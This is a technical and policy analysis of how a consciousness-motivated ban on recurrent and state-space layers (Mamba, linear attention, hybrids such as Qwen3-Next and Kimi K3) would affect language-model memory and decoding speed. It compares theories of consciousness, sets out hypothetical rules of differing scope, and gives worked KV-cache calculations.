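# What AI developers would lose if recurrent and state-space architectures were restricted

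## How language models read, remember and generate text

A computation is recurrent when it feeds its own earlier results back into itself. Recurrence appears on published lists of properties that might indicate consciousness in an AI system, including the one that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) draws from neuroscientific theories. Many recent language models contain recurrent layers because these make long texts cheaper to process, so a precautionary rule against recurrent designs would raise developers' costs. The size of the increase depends on what a language model has to keep in memory as it works through a text, and on what other methods could do the same job.

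### Tokens, layers and attention

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

The model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer uses its weights to turn that vector into a new one. Weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in use. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

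Much of the arithmetic in a layer treats every token separately. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens, and it is the core of the transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and on which nearly all current language models build. An attention layer computes three further vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. For token number t, the layer multiplies the query with the key of every token up to t, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

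o_t = sum over i ≤ t of softmax(q_t · k_i / √d) v_i

Here d is the length of a key. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (Xu, Khaira and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The apple tastes sweet", where the query for "sweet" gives "apple" a share of 65%.

A full-attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so it can use information from anywhere in the preceding text. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many.

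The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so serving software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows by the same amount with every token. Patel and Singh's figures for LLaMA-3 8B work out to about 130 kilobytes per token, or 17.2 gigabytes at 128K tokens, which is more than the model's weights take up.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two stages. Prefill reads the prompt and builds the KV cache, then decode generates the answer. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the different demands the two stages place on a chip.

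In prefill all the tokens of the prompt are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, and computation usually limits the speed. In decode the chip has to generate tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before it. For every new token it fetches the weights again, along with the whole KV cache, and does very little arithmetic with them, so memory traffic limits the speed and the arithmetic units sit idle much of the time. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that in Alibaba's Qwen3, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as prefill does.

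Prefill can also run into the memory limit. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes this happening in systems that store large KV caches outside the GPU's own memory and load them back when a user returns to the same text.

Operators reduce the problem in decode by batching, which means grouping many users' requests so that each fetched weight serves all of them at once. This raises throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces per second. But batching does not let users share cache reads, because each user has a different text and therefore a different cache. Patel and Singh point out that attention during decode stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. Hardware progress is not closing the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth either. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's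 GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

Users notice this as latency, or delay. A long prompt postpones the first token of the answer because there is more to prefill, and it slows every later token because there is more cache to read.

### A memory of fixed size

A recurrent layer has no growing store. It summarises everything so far in a state of fixed size and updates that state at each token. The simplest version used in current language models needs two lines:

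S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

o_t = S_t q_t

The query q, key k and value v are the same kinds of vector as before, and the state S is a matrix. The product v_t k_t^T is a matrix containing every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. Adding it to the state writes the new key-value pair into memory. The factor a_t, a number between 0 and 1, scales down what the state already holds. Multiplying the state by a query reads from the memory.

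A small example shows why this works and where it fails. Suppose each key has two entries and a_t equals 1, so that nothing fades. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). A query of (1, 0) then returns v_1, the first token's value, as if the layer had looked it up in a table. Now a third token arrives with the key (0.6, 0.8). Two dimensions have no room for a third independent direction, so the new key overlaps with the old ones, and the query (1, 0) returns v_1 + 0.6 v_3, which mixes the first value with part of the third. Real layers have much longer keys and therefore more room, but *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) notes that the length of the keys limits how many key-value pairs a state can hold without such collisions.

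In return, a recurrent layer's state takes up as much memory after a hundred thousand tokens as after a hundred, and each decoding step reads the same amount. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe this tradeoff in terms of compression. Attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress the text at all, while a recurrent layer gains efficiency by compressing the text but is limited by how well it does so.

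This update is closely related to attention. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) replaced the softmax with a simpler similarity function, which allows the multiplications to be regrouped. The layer can then keep a running sum of the products of values and keys and apply the query once to that sum, instead of comparing the query with each stored key and then averaging the values. This form of attention, called linear attention, runs as a recurrent layer. With exact softmax, the regrouping would need a state of infinite size.

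Plain linear attention has no fading (a_t = 1), and Lightning Attention fades by a fixed schedule. Mamba-2 adds a learned decay by computing a_t from the current token, so training can shape when the network keeps past information and when it clears it. Gated DeltaNet also corrects the state, removing some or all of the old value stored under a key before writing the new one.

Mamba-2 comes from a different line of work, on state-space models. The term "state-space model" comes from control theory, where it covers almost any process with a hidden state. In language modeling, it means a family of recurrent layers that update the state by a linear rule, h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t, and read it out as y_t = C h_t, where x is the input and A, B and C are matrices. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, proved that a large class of state-space models and a large class of linear-attention layers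 are the same computation written in two notations. They also showed that this computation can be done either token by token, as a recurrence, or for all tokens together, as a matrix multiplication that closely resembles attention without the softmax.

### From LSTM to hybrids

Recurrence is the older idea. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, carries a state from step to step and uses learned gates to control what stays in that state. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues still counted LSTMs among the state-of-the-art approaches to language modelling and translation.

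"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) objected to recurrent networks such as LSTMs because their training is hard to parallelize. An LSTM needs the state after one token before it can compute the state after the next, so it must process each training text in order, which leaves hardware built for thousands of simultaneous operations largely idle. Attention has no such dependence, and the whole text is known in advance during training, so an attention layer can process all positions at once. The larger of the paper's two transformers trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier English–German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation.

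"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) compared how many operations recurrent and attention layers need. For a text of n tokens, each represented by a vector with d entries, a recurrent layer of the kind used then needs on the order of n·d² operations, and an attention layer needs on the order of n²·d. Attention therefore needs fewer operations when n is smaller than d. This was normally the case in 2017, when models processed single sentences and used vectors with 512 entries. Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, in some cases millions, and at such lengths attention needs more operations than the older recurrent layers.

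Recurrence came back in forms that can be trained in parallel. One was linear attention, in 2020. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced another, a state-space model called S4. S4 applies the same update at every step, so it can train as a convolution, an operation that covers the whole text at once, and then switch to recurrence for generation. It generated text and images 60 times faster than a standard transformer and came close to matching a transformer at language modelling.

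S4's fixed update was also its weakness, because the model could not keep some tokens and skip others based on their content. Mamba, in 2023, made the update depend on the input. That ruled out S4's convolution, so Gu and Dao had to write a special GPU algorithm to keep training fast. Mamba-2 simplified the decay to a single number per step, which lets GPUs use their matrix-multiplication units. Dao and Gu measured its core layer at two to eight times the speed of Mamba's.

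In all of these models, unlike in the LSTM, the new state depends linearly on the old one. A chain of linear steps can be multiplied out, so a computer can cut a text into chunks, process each chunk much as attention does, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. In *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, a survey of the revival of recurrence, Tiezzi, Casoni and colleagues (2024) name linearity as one of the main reasons for its success. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers observed that almost all large language models of the day lacked recurrence, that most had been LSTMs only a few years before, and that recurrence could easily gain ground again.

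Developers seldom use recurrent layers on their own, because a compressed state is bad at returning one exact detail from a long text, and attention is good at it. Most who use them build hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Raschka, who compares the architectures of openly released models, describes several. Qwen3-Next has 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers. Kimi Linear has 7 attention layers and 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay for each channel of the state. Ling 2.5 has seven Lightning Attention layers for each attention layer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and only 6 attention layers, and the rest are feed-forward layers, which do not mix tokens. Hybrids still keep a KV cache that grows with the text, but for fewer layers.

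### What to compare recurrence with

Developers can also shrink the cache, or the traffic it causes, without recurrence. Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to the most recent tokens, for example the last 128. Sparse attention keeps the whole history in memory but reads only selected parts for each new token. Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, stores the keys and values in compressed form. Patel and Singh estimate that this cuts the cache to roughly a tenth of its original size.

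The value of recurrence thus depends on what it is compared with. Comparing a recurrent model with full attention shows how much less computation long texts require than they did in 2017. Many of the best-known figures come from this comparison, including the 60-fold speed-up of S4 and the fivefold throughput that Gu and Dao report for Mamba. But a developer under a restriction would use the best design the rule still allowed, not the transformer of 2017, and so would lose the difference in performance between that design and the best recurrent one.

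The memory a recurrent hybrid appears to save can depend heavily on which transformer it is compared with. According to Patel and Singh, the cache of LLaMA-2 7B would take 68.7 gigabytes at 128K tokens, while that of the slightly larger LLaMA-3 8B takes 17.2. LLaMA-3 has no recurrent layers. Its cache is smaller because an attention layer runs many copies of its operation in parallel, and in LLaMA-3 groups of these copies share one set of keys and values. Comparing a recurrent hybrid with LLaMA-2 would attribute this fourfold saving to recurrence, in addition to what recurrence itself saves.

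## What a rule against recurrence would cover

How much developers would lose also depends on which designs a rule would forbid. The theories behind such a rule describe brains, and their central term, "recurrence", can be applied to software in more than one way.

### Recurrence in the visual system

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is mainly a theory of conscious vision. When an image reaches the eye, signals first travel up through a series of visual areas. Lamme holds that this feedforward sweep can pick out features and sort them into categories without producing any experience. If the stimulus is strong enough, higher areas then send signals back to lower ones. In his theory, this feedback binds the features into an organised scene that the person consciously sees.

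Much of the evidence comes from masking experiments. An experimenter flashes a picture and follows it almost at once with a second picture, the mask. Subjects have no experience of the first picture, yet it can still speed up their response to a related item. According to Lamme, the first picture's feedforward sweep finishes, but the early visual areas are already processing the mask when feedback about the first picture arrives. Magnetic stimulation of the brain gives similar results. Butlin and colleagues take both as signs that feedforward activity in the primary visual cortex is not enough for consciousness.

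That finding is about human vision, and rival theorists explain it differently. Some think the masked picture stays unconscious because it never reaches the wider network that makes information available for reasoning and report. Even Lamme's supporters can read his theory in ways that leave little for a regulator to do. The theory may apply only to vision, or consciousness may depend on the particular neurotransmitters and receptors that feedback recruits in the brain, in which case no computer could be conscious, whatever its architecture.

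### From feedback loops to an indicator

Butlin and colleagues set those readings aside and assume computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They then had to decide what counts as recurrence in a computer. In the brain, a neuron's output can loop back and affect that neuron's later input. They call this implementational recurrence because it depends on physical parts that process information repeatedly.

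A computer can get the same results without a physical loop. Suppose a network updates its state h from each new input x by a fixed function f, so that h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t). After three inputs the state is

h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)

This also describes a feedforward network with three layers that each apply the same f with the same weights. Any finite run of a network with feedback can be unfolded in this way. The repetition remains after unfolding. Butlin and colleagues use the term "algorithmic recurrence" for this repeated application of the same operations to their own earlier results, whatever the hardware layout.

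Butlin and colleagues' first indicator, RPT-1, is "input modules using algorithmic recurrence". They chose the algorithmic version partly because almost no current system would have implementational recurrence, since standard AI software does not assign each simulated neuron its own hardware. Whether this choice fits Lamme's theory is open to dispute. In 2019, Doerig and colleagues took the theory to require physical loops and criticised it on that ground. They argued that if every recurrent network has a feedforward network with the same outputs, no experiment based on what subjects do or report can show that the loops matter. Lamme has since told Butlin and colleagues that the weaker, algorithmic reading is also possible.

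RPT-1 also has support from outside Lamme's theory. People experience change, as when they watch a bird fly from one perch to another, and a system can represent change only if it retains information about the past and uses it in the present. Butlin and colleagues think algorithmic recurrence is therefore likely to be necessary for experience with a human-like sense of time. They concede that experience might instead be a rapid series of snapshots, and that people with severe amnesia are still conscious even though their experiences seem brief and disjointed.

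Other indicators on Butlin and colleagues' list depend on algorithmic recurrence, which they label RPT-1. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a central workspace with limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised modules. Two of the four indicators drawn from that theory, the broadcast and the ability to query modules one after another, entail RPT-1. Predictive coding, in which a system constantly corrects its own predictions of its input, entails it as well. A system without algorithmic recurrence therefore lacks several indicators, and Butlin and colleagues call such systems "significantly worse candidates for consciousness". They suggest, however, that RPT-1 may be a necessary condition that does not make consciousness much more likely when it occurs alone.

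The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory equates consciousness with a quantity that measures how strongly the parts of a physical system act on one another as a whole. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers notes that a feedforward system scores zero on this measure. A network with physical loops can therefore have a positive score while its unfolded version, which gives the same answers, scores zero. The theory also applies to the device, not the program. A GPU has the same wiring whether it runs Mamba or a transformer, so on Tononi's theory a rule about software architecture would achieve nothing. A useful rule would have to cover chips, such as those in which each artificial neuron is a separate circuit.

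This disagreement is part of a larger one about which level of description matters for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels, including a computational level and a level of intrinsic causal structure. A rule based on RPT-1 rests on the uncertain assumption that the computational level is decisive. The paper's illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on which level the assessor considers decisive as on how the assessor reads the evidence.

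### Which designs are recurrent

Butlin and colleagues count LSTMs and other classic recurrent networks as having RPT-1. Newer designs have to be judged against the definition.

When a model with Mamba or linear attention layers generates text, each of these layers applies the same update to its own earlier state once per token, so the layer is recurrent. This recurrence is limited. In Mamba-2, the decay depends only on the current token, while an LSTM's gates also depend on the layer's previous output. Information also doesn't flow from higher layers back to lower ones, which is the direction that matters in Lamme's account of vision. But stacked LSTMs lack that downward flow too, so RPT-1 evidently does not require it.

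The parallel form of these layers is a harder case. Without decay, a linear-attention layer can compute its output as

o_t = sum over i ≤ t of (q_t · k_i) v_i

No state appears in this expression. An unfolded network still performs every update in sequence, with shared weights, but this sum skips the intermediate states. Under a strict reading of the definition, the same layer is therefore recurrent when it generates an answer and non-recurrent when it processes a prompt in a single block. In practice, software usually splits a long prompt into chunks and passes a state from one to the next, so some recurrence remains. A developer could try to avoid the rule by always computing the sum, but the layer would then have to keep every earlier key and value, and would lose the fixed-size memory that made it attractive. Developers would thus lose about as much whether a rule targets the architecture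 or the computation as the machine runs it.

A hybrid model is recurrent if any of its layers is recurrent. Qwen3-Next meets this definition, and so would a model with a single recurrent layer. A regulator could set a threshold for how many layers must be recurrent, but there is no theoretical basis for choosing one.

**The KV cache.** An attention layer stores results from earlier tokens in a cache, and each step appends an entry without processing the existing ones again. In a transformer with 48 layers, any stored number is at most 48 layers of processing away from the text, however long the text is, and each layer normally has its own weights. A recurrent layer applies the same update at every token, so its state after 100,000 tokens is the product of 100,000 applications of that update. This difference is a good reason to treat the cache as a store rather than as recurrence, although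 one could describe it as a state because each step adds to the old cache. The argument from the experience of time is less clear on this point, since a cache does retain the past and let it affect the present.

Sliding-window attention has a memory of fixed size, like a recurrent layer, but it computes each entry once and later discards it. Information can travel further than the window because each layer reads from the one below. With a window of 128 tokens and 24 layers, it can travel about 3,000 tokens in at most 24 processing steps. A rule that defined recurrence by the size of the memory would therefore cover sliding-window attention, even though it is not recurrent.

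**Looped models.** A looped model runs its data through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Developers use this design to get more computation from fewer weights. A looped model is almost exactly the unfolded network of the earlier formula. It is also closer to Lamme's picture than Mamba is, because the output of the loop's top layer goes back into its bottom layer. Yet it can consist entirely of attention layers and have no fixed-size state. The definition has borderline cases here too. Some small models reuse one set of weights in two neighbouring layers to save storage, and those layers already form a loop of length two.

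### The loop through the model's own output

Every language model that writes one token at a time feeds its output back in as input. People disagree about whether this is recurrence in the relevant sense.

Taken literally, the definition of recurrence covers text generation by an ordinary transformer, because the same weights run again for each token on input that includes their own earlier output. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Feeding output back in is also the only way an ordinary transformer's top layers can affect its bottom layers.

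A language model takes each token it generates as input for the next step, but this loop carries very little information. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens sends back at most 17 bits per step, which is enough to identify one token. A single 128-by-128 state matrix in a recurrent layer holds 16,384 numbers, and a layer usually has many such matrices. The KV cache carries far more than 17 bits from one step to the next, but only from lower layers to higher ones. The loop also runs through software outside the network, which picks the token. If a user typed the same words into the prompt, the network would perform the same computation on them. RPT-1 requires recurrence in input modules, the parts that turn raw input into representations, while this loop feeds the final output of the entire model back in as input.

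*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* takes a position between the two. Chalmers grants that recirculating past outputs gives language models "a limited form of recurrence", and that recirculating past inputs gives them a limited memory. But he finds it plausible that GPT-style models lack the recurrent processing that consciousness may require, and lists "genuine recurrence and genuine memory" among the remaining challenges. That also seems the most reasonable reading of RPT-1, though it depends on a judgement about how much information has to return and where it has to go. A model that fed back its last internal vector instead of a token would remove the 17-bit limit and would be hard to distinguish from a looped model.

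### Three versions of the rule

These cases suggest three rules, all hypothetical.

The narrow rule bars recurrent layers in large language models. It covers Mamba, linear attention and every hybrid that contains either. An inspector could enforce it by reading a model's list of layers. Its weakness is that it follows architecture names more closely than the theory, since it forbids Mamba but permits looped models.

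The wide rule, which fits RPT-1 best, bars all algorithmic recurrence inside a network, whatever the network is for. It adds looped models and applies well beyond chatbots, to speech recognisers and the small recurrent networks that process sensor readings.

The widest rule would also treat feeding a model's output back to it as recurrence. It would bar every current language model that generates text, even those made only of attention layers. This includes diffusion models, which start from a rough version of the whole text and revise it over many passes, because each pass takes the previous pass's output as input. The rule would still allow models that read a text once and return a label or a score, such as spam filters.

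| Design | Narrow rule | Wide rule | Widest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, linear attention and hybrids | barred | barred | barred |
| Looped language models built from attention | allowed | barred | barred |
| Recurrent speech and sensor models | allowed | barred | barred |
| Text generators with only attention (full, sliding-window, sparse or latent) and no loop | allowed | allowed | barred |
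| Attention models that read once and return a label | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The widest rule would in effect ban generative language models, so the efficiency of recurrent layers would hardly matter. Developers could choose between architectures only under the narrow and wide rules.

### Who has proposed restrictions

Philosophers have proposed limits on work that might create conscious AI, though not on recurrence as such. In 2021 Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. As Chandaria and colleagues summarise the worry, a conscious system might be able to suffer, and people could copy such systems and run them at high speed, which would multiply the suffering enormously. Metzinger's moratorium would cover a recurrent model only if somebody judged that building it knowingly risked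 producing consciousness.

Eric Schwitzgebel, first with Mara Garza, has argued for a "policy of the excluded middle", under which developers should build only systems that clearly have moral status or clearly lack it. A ban on recurrence would serve this policy if it made systems of doubtful status clearly unconscious, but removing a single indicator of consciousness seems unlikely to do that.

In 2025, Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas published principles for research organisations that would allow work towards conscious AI only where it helps people understand the subject and its risks, and where safeguards against suffering are in place. The principles also recommend a phased approach and caution about sharing knowledge that irresponsible developers could use. They cover how to conduct research and leave the choice of architecture to the researchers.

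No law or published laboratory policy appears to name recurrence as of December 2026. The broadest proposal before the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Its structure could in principle accommodate a ban on recurrence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The reported characteristics are all things a system can do. Reason names automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

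The bill's other provisions also don't depend on a system's architecture. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause on advanced AI applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. If a hybrid and a plain transformer were trained with the same number of operations, the pause would apply to both or to neither.

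Two phrases in the bill might still cause confusion. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI that designs better AI and has nothing to do with recurrent layers. A lawyer might also argue that a linear-attention layer modifies its own functions, since it rewrites a matrix at every token and then multiplies new queries by it. That reading is too broad, because it would cover every language model with a KV cache, since a growing cache also changes how the model responds to the next token. But the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which is loose enough to give a future regulator some room to include recurrence.

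### Whether recurrence is a sensible target

The obvious objection is that algorithmic recurrence is very common. Butlin and colleagues themselves call it "a weak condition that many AI systems already meet". A thermostat that smooths its readings with a running average, m_t = 0.9 m_(t-1) + 0.1 x_t, applies the same operation to its previous result at every step. This update has the same form as Mamba-2's, with a single number as the state. Since nobody proposes to protect thermostats, a property they share with language models seems a poor guide to which language models deserve concern.

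Defenders of a rule can reply that a ban relies on what the absence of recurrence shows, which the objection doesn't address. If recurrence is necessary for consciousness, a system without it is not conscious, however capable it is and whatever it says about itself. Few other properties would offer that assurance so easily. An inspector can look for recurrence in a network's design, whereas several other indicators require someone to work out what the network has learned.

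How much assurance a ban on recurrence gives that a system isn't conscious depends on how likely it is that consciousness requires recurrence. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers considers it reasonable to give at least a one-in-three chance to each of six possible requirements: biology, sensory grounding, self-models, recurrent processing, a global workspace and unified agency. If each had exactly a one-in-three chance and the six were independent, a system that lacked all of them would have a (2/3)^6, or about 9%, chance of being conscious. A system with only recurrence would have a (2/3)^5, or about 13%, chance, so a ban would lower the probability by about four percentage points. Chalmers warns against taking the figures seriously as measurements, and the six requirements are not independent.

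A global workspace of the kind Butlin and colleagues describe needs recurrence, so a ban on recurrence would block both, which strengthens the case for a rule. The same rough arithmetic puts a system with both at (2/3)^4, or 20%, and the ban would cut this by more than half. The rule would therefore make more difference to future systems with a workspace than to today's hybrids, whose recurrent layers serve mainly to save memory. Developers might also lose more by giving up those future systems. Chandaria and colleagues argue that the indicators of consciousness overlap closely with the features that general intelligence requires, though they acknowledge that this claim is speculative and contested.

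The reply is also weak because text generators feed their own output back in as input. If that loop counts as recurrence, every text generator is already recurrent, and removing Mamba layers from some of them would not change that. The narrow rule would then burden developers without providing any assurance. It makes sense only to someone who thinks that a state inside the network matters and a token fed back in does not, but that person would have the same reason to bar looped models, which the narrow rule permits.

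## What calculation predicts about memory and speed

Under both the narrow and the wide rule, the developer of a hybrid would have to replace its recurrent layers, and the simplest replacement is more of the attention layers the model already has. The model's published dimensions are enough to calculate the swap's effect on memory and a rough upper limit on its effect on speed.

### The two memories of a hybrid

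A hybrid keeps a KV cache for its attention layers and a fixed-size state for its recurrent layers. Both kinds of layer run several copies of their operation in parallel, known as heads, and an attention layer's KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values that it stores for each token. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, counts the numbers that each memory holds:

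KV cache = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × head size × tokens

state = recurrent layers × heads × key size × value size

The cache formula includes a 2 because the cache holds both a key and a value. Only this formula includes the length of the text.

Shin's main example is Qwen3.5-4B, a small hybrid with 4 billion weights. Qwen lists 8 attention layers with 4 KV heads of size 256, and 24 Gated DeltaNet layers with 32 heads, whose keys and values have size 128. The cache therefore grows by 2 × 8 × 4 × 256 = 16,384 numbers per token, while the state always holds 24 × 32 × 128 × 128, or about 12.6 million, numbers. The two are the same size at 768 tokens, about a page of English. At 262,144 tokens, the longest text the model accepts without special settings, the cache is 341 times as large as the state.

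In this model, recurrence starts to save memory beyond 256 tokens, not 768, when a single recurrent layer is compared with the attention layer that would replace it. One Gated DeltaNet layer holds 524,288 numbers, while one attention layer adds 2,048 per token, so the two are the same size at 256 tokens. For texts under 256 tokens, a ban would slightly reduce the memory each user needs.

### Time per generated token

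In decode, the chip fetches the weights once per step for the whole batch, and each user's cache and state separately. If fetching takes up all the time, then

time per step ≈ (weights + users × memory per user) / memory bandwidth

*All About Transformer Inference*, from How To Scale Your Model, derives this formula for ordinary transformers, where the memory per user is just the KV cache. A hybrid also needs memory for each user's state.

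Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid, can be compared with a hypothetical version whose 32 layers are all attention layers of the kind it already has. Each model's weights take up about 8 GB at 16 bits per number. The cache grows by 33 KB per token in the hybrid and by 131 KB in the all-attention version. On the same chip, both models have the same bandwidth, so their speeds are inversely proportional to the number of bytes each has to fetch.

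| Text per user | Users | Hybrid fetches | All-attention version fetches | Hybrid is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 8.09 GB | 8.26 GB | 2% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16 | 9.45 GB | 12.2 GB | 29% |
| 128,000 tokens | 1 | 12.2 GB | 24.8 GB | 2.0 times |
| 128,000 tokens | 16 | 75.5 GB | 276 GB | 3.7 times |

For a short chat with one user, almost all of the memory traffic is weights, which both versions have to fetch, so recurrence hardly matters. It matters more with longer text or larger batches, because the caches then make up a larger share of the traffic. The advantage can't exceed a factor of 4, because the hybrid has 8 attention layers and the other version has 32.

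The table does not count the writes a recurrent layer makes to save its state at every step. Including them lowers the 29% to about 24% and barely changes the other figures.

Memory capacity also leads to the same limit. On a GPU with 80 GB, the hybrid could serve 17 users with 128,000 tokens each, while the all-attention version could serve only 4. Both would then read nearly the whole memory at each step, so their steps would take about the same time, and the hybrid would produce roughly four times as many tokens per second. The last line of the table understates the all-attention version's disadvantage, because its 276 GB would require four of these GPUs.

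### What the formula leaves out

These figures are idealised because the formula assumes that the chip reads at full bandwidth and that all other work happens at the same time. *How To Scale Your Model* points out that real software does not overlap reading and arithmetic perfectly. When several chips share a model, they also have to exchange data, and Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* counts this network time separately from arithmetic and memory time. Any such delay that is the same for both designs shrinks the hybrid's relative advantage.

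The formula is also inaccurate for very large batches. On Google's TPU v5e chip, with 16-bit weights, arithmetic takes longer than fetching the weights once a batch exceeds about 240 users. Beyond that size, each additional user increases the time the feed-forward layers take, and recurrence does not prevent this increase.

Still, counting bytes is a useful check on measured results. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) tested a sliding window that keeps 30% of the cache. Based on the byte count, the window can be at most 1.60 times as fast as full attention at 128K tokens. In tests, the same window was 6.92 times as fast as full-attention code that used only 5% of the GPU's bandwidth, 2.82 times as fast as code that used 12%, and 1.29 times as fast as code that used 78%. A speed-up well above the limit from the byte count is therefore a reason to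 suspect that the older design ran on slow code.

### How the baseline changes the headline

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use latent attention. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, calculated that it needs 24.2 GiB of memory for a text of 1,048,576 tokens, including 0.2 GiB for the recurrent state (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). A dense stack of the same depth, with uncompressed keys and values in every layer, would need about 2.5 TiB, or 107 times as much.

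Moonshot's technical report did not give all the dimensions, so Rizwan and colleagues assumed some of them. They used 16 bits per number, a compressed entry of 512 numbers per token in each latent-attention layer, and 96 heads with a 128-by-128 state in each recurrent layer. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the same dimensions for the released configuration.

Software that runs the model uses a little more memory than calculated. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), the cache takes about 27 KB per token, compared with 24 KB under the assumptions. Each 128-by-128 state takes 64 KB, or 32 bits per number. With these figures, the total at a million tokens would be about 27.4 GiB.

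The calculation is sound, but most of the factor of 107 comes from compression rather than recurrence. K3's remaining attention layers compress the cache with latent attention and the dense stack does not, so the factor includes the effects of both. With latent attention in all 93 layers and the same assumptions, the cache would take 93 GiB. Compression therefore accounts for a factor of about 28, and recurrence for a factor of 3.8.

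| 93 layers without recurrence | Memory at 1,048,576 tokens | Compared with K3's 24.2 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, separate keys and values for all 96 heads | 4,464 GiB | 184 times |
| Dense stack of Rizwan and colleagues | 2,581 GiB | 107 times |
| Full attention, 8 KV heads of size 128, as in LLaMA-3 8B | 372 GiB | 15 times |
| Latent attention | 93 GiB | 3.8 times |

The figure of 184 is calculated from SGLang's *Kimi K3*, which gives 48 KB per layer per token for uncompressed attention of this shape. The dense stack of Rizwan and colleagues works out to about 28 KB, so "ordinary attention" can refer to designs with different cache sizes. Using the larger cache entries that LMSYS reports, SGLang calculates about 105 GB for the all-latent case. The hybrid's cache grows in the same proportion, so the ratio stays close to 4.

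The last row applies to developers under either the narrow or the wide rule. Moonshot already knows how to build the kind of model in that row, since K3's predecessor, K2.5, used latent attention in all 61 layers.

A recurrent layer also takes longer to start saving memory when the attention layer it is compared with has a well-compressed cache. In Qwen3.5-4B, a recurrent layer needs less memory than an attention layer from 256 tokens on. In K3, the state of one recurrent layer holds about 1.6 million numbers, while a latent-attention layer adds only 512 per token, so the two need equal memory at about 3,000 tokens. With the state stored at 32 bits and the slightly larger cache entries used in practice, that point rises to about 5,500 tokens, which is longer than many chats get.

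SemiAnalysis quotes Moonshot as saying that Kimi Delta Attention makes decoding up to 6.3 times faster at a million tokens. Reducing the number of latent-attention layers from 93 to 24 can cut cache traffic by a factor of at most 3.9, so something else must have contributed to the speedup, perhaps less compression or slower code in the baseline, or a difference in batch size.

Reported cost savings also depend on which model is used for comparison. Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Every Attention Matters* that their Ring-linear hybrids cut the cost of inference to a tenth of that of a 32-billion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token. Compared with their own earlier Ring models, the saving is a little over half. The tenfold figure includes the benefit of a sparser design, in which each token uses only a small part of the weights, and developers would keep that benefit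 under a ban on recurrence.

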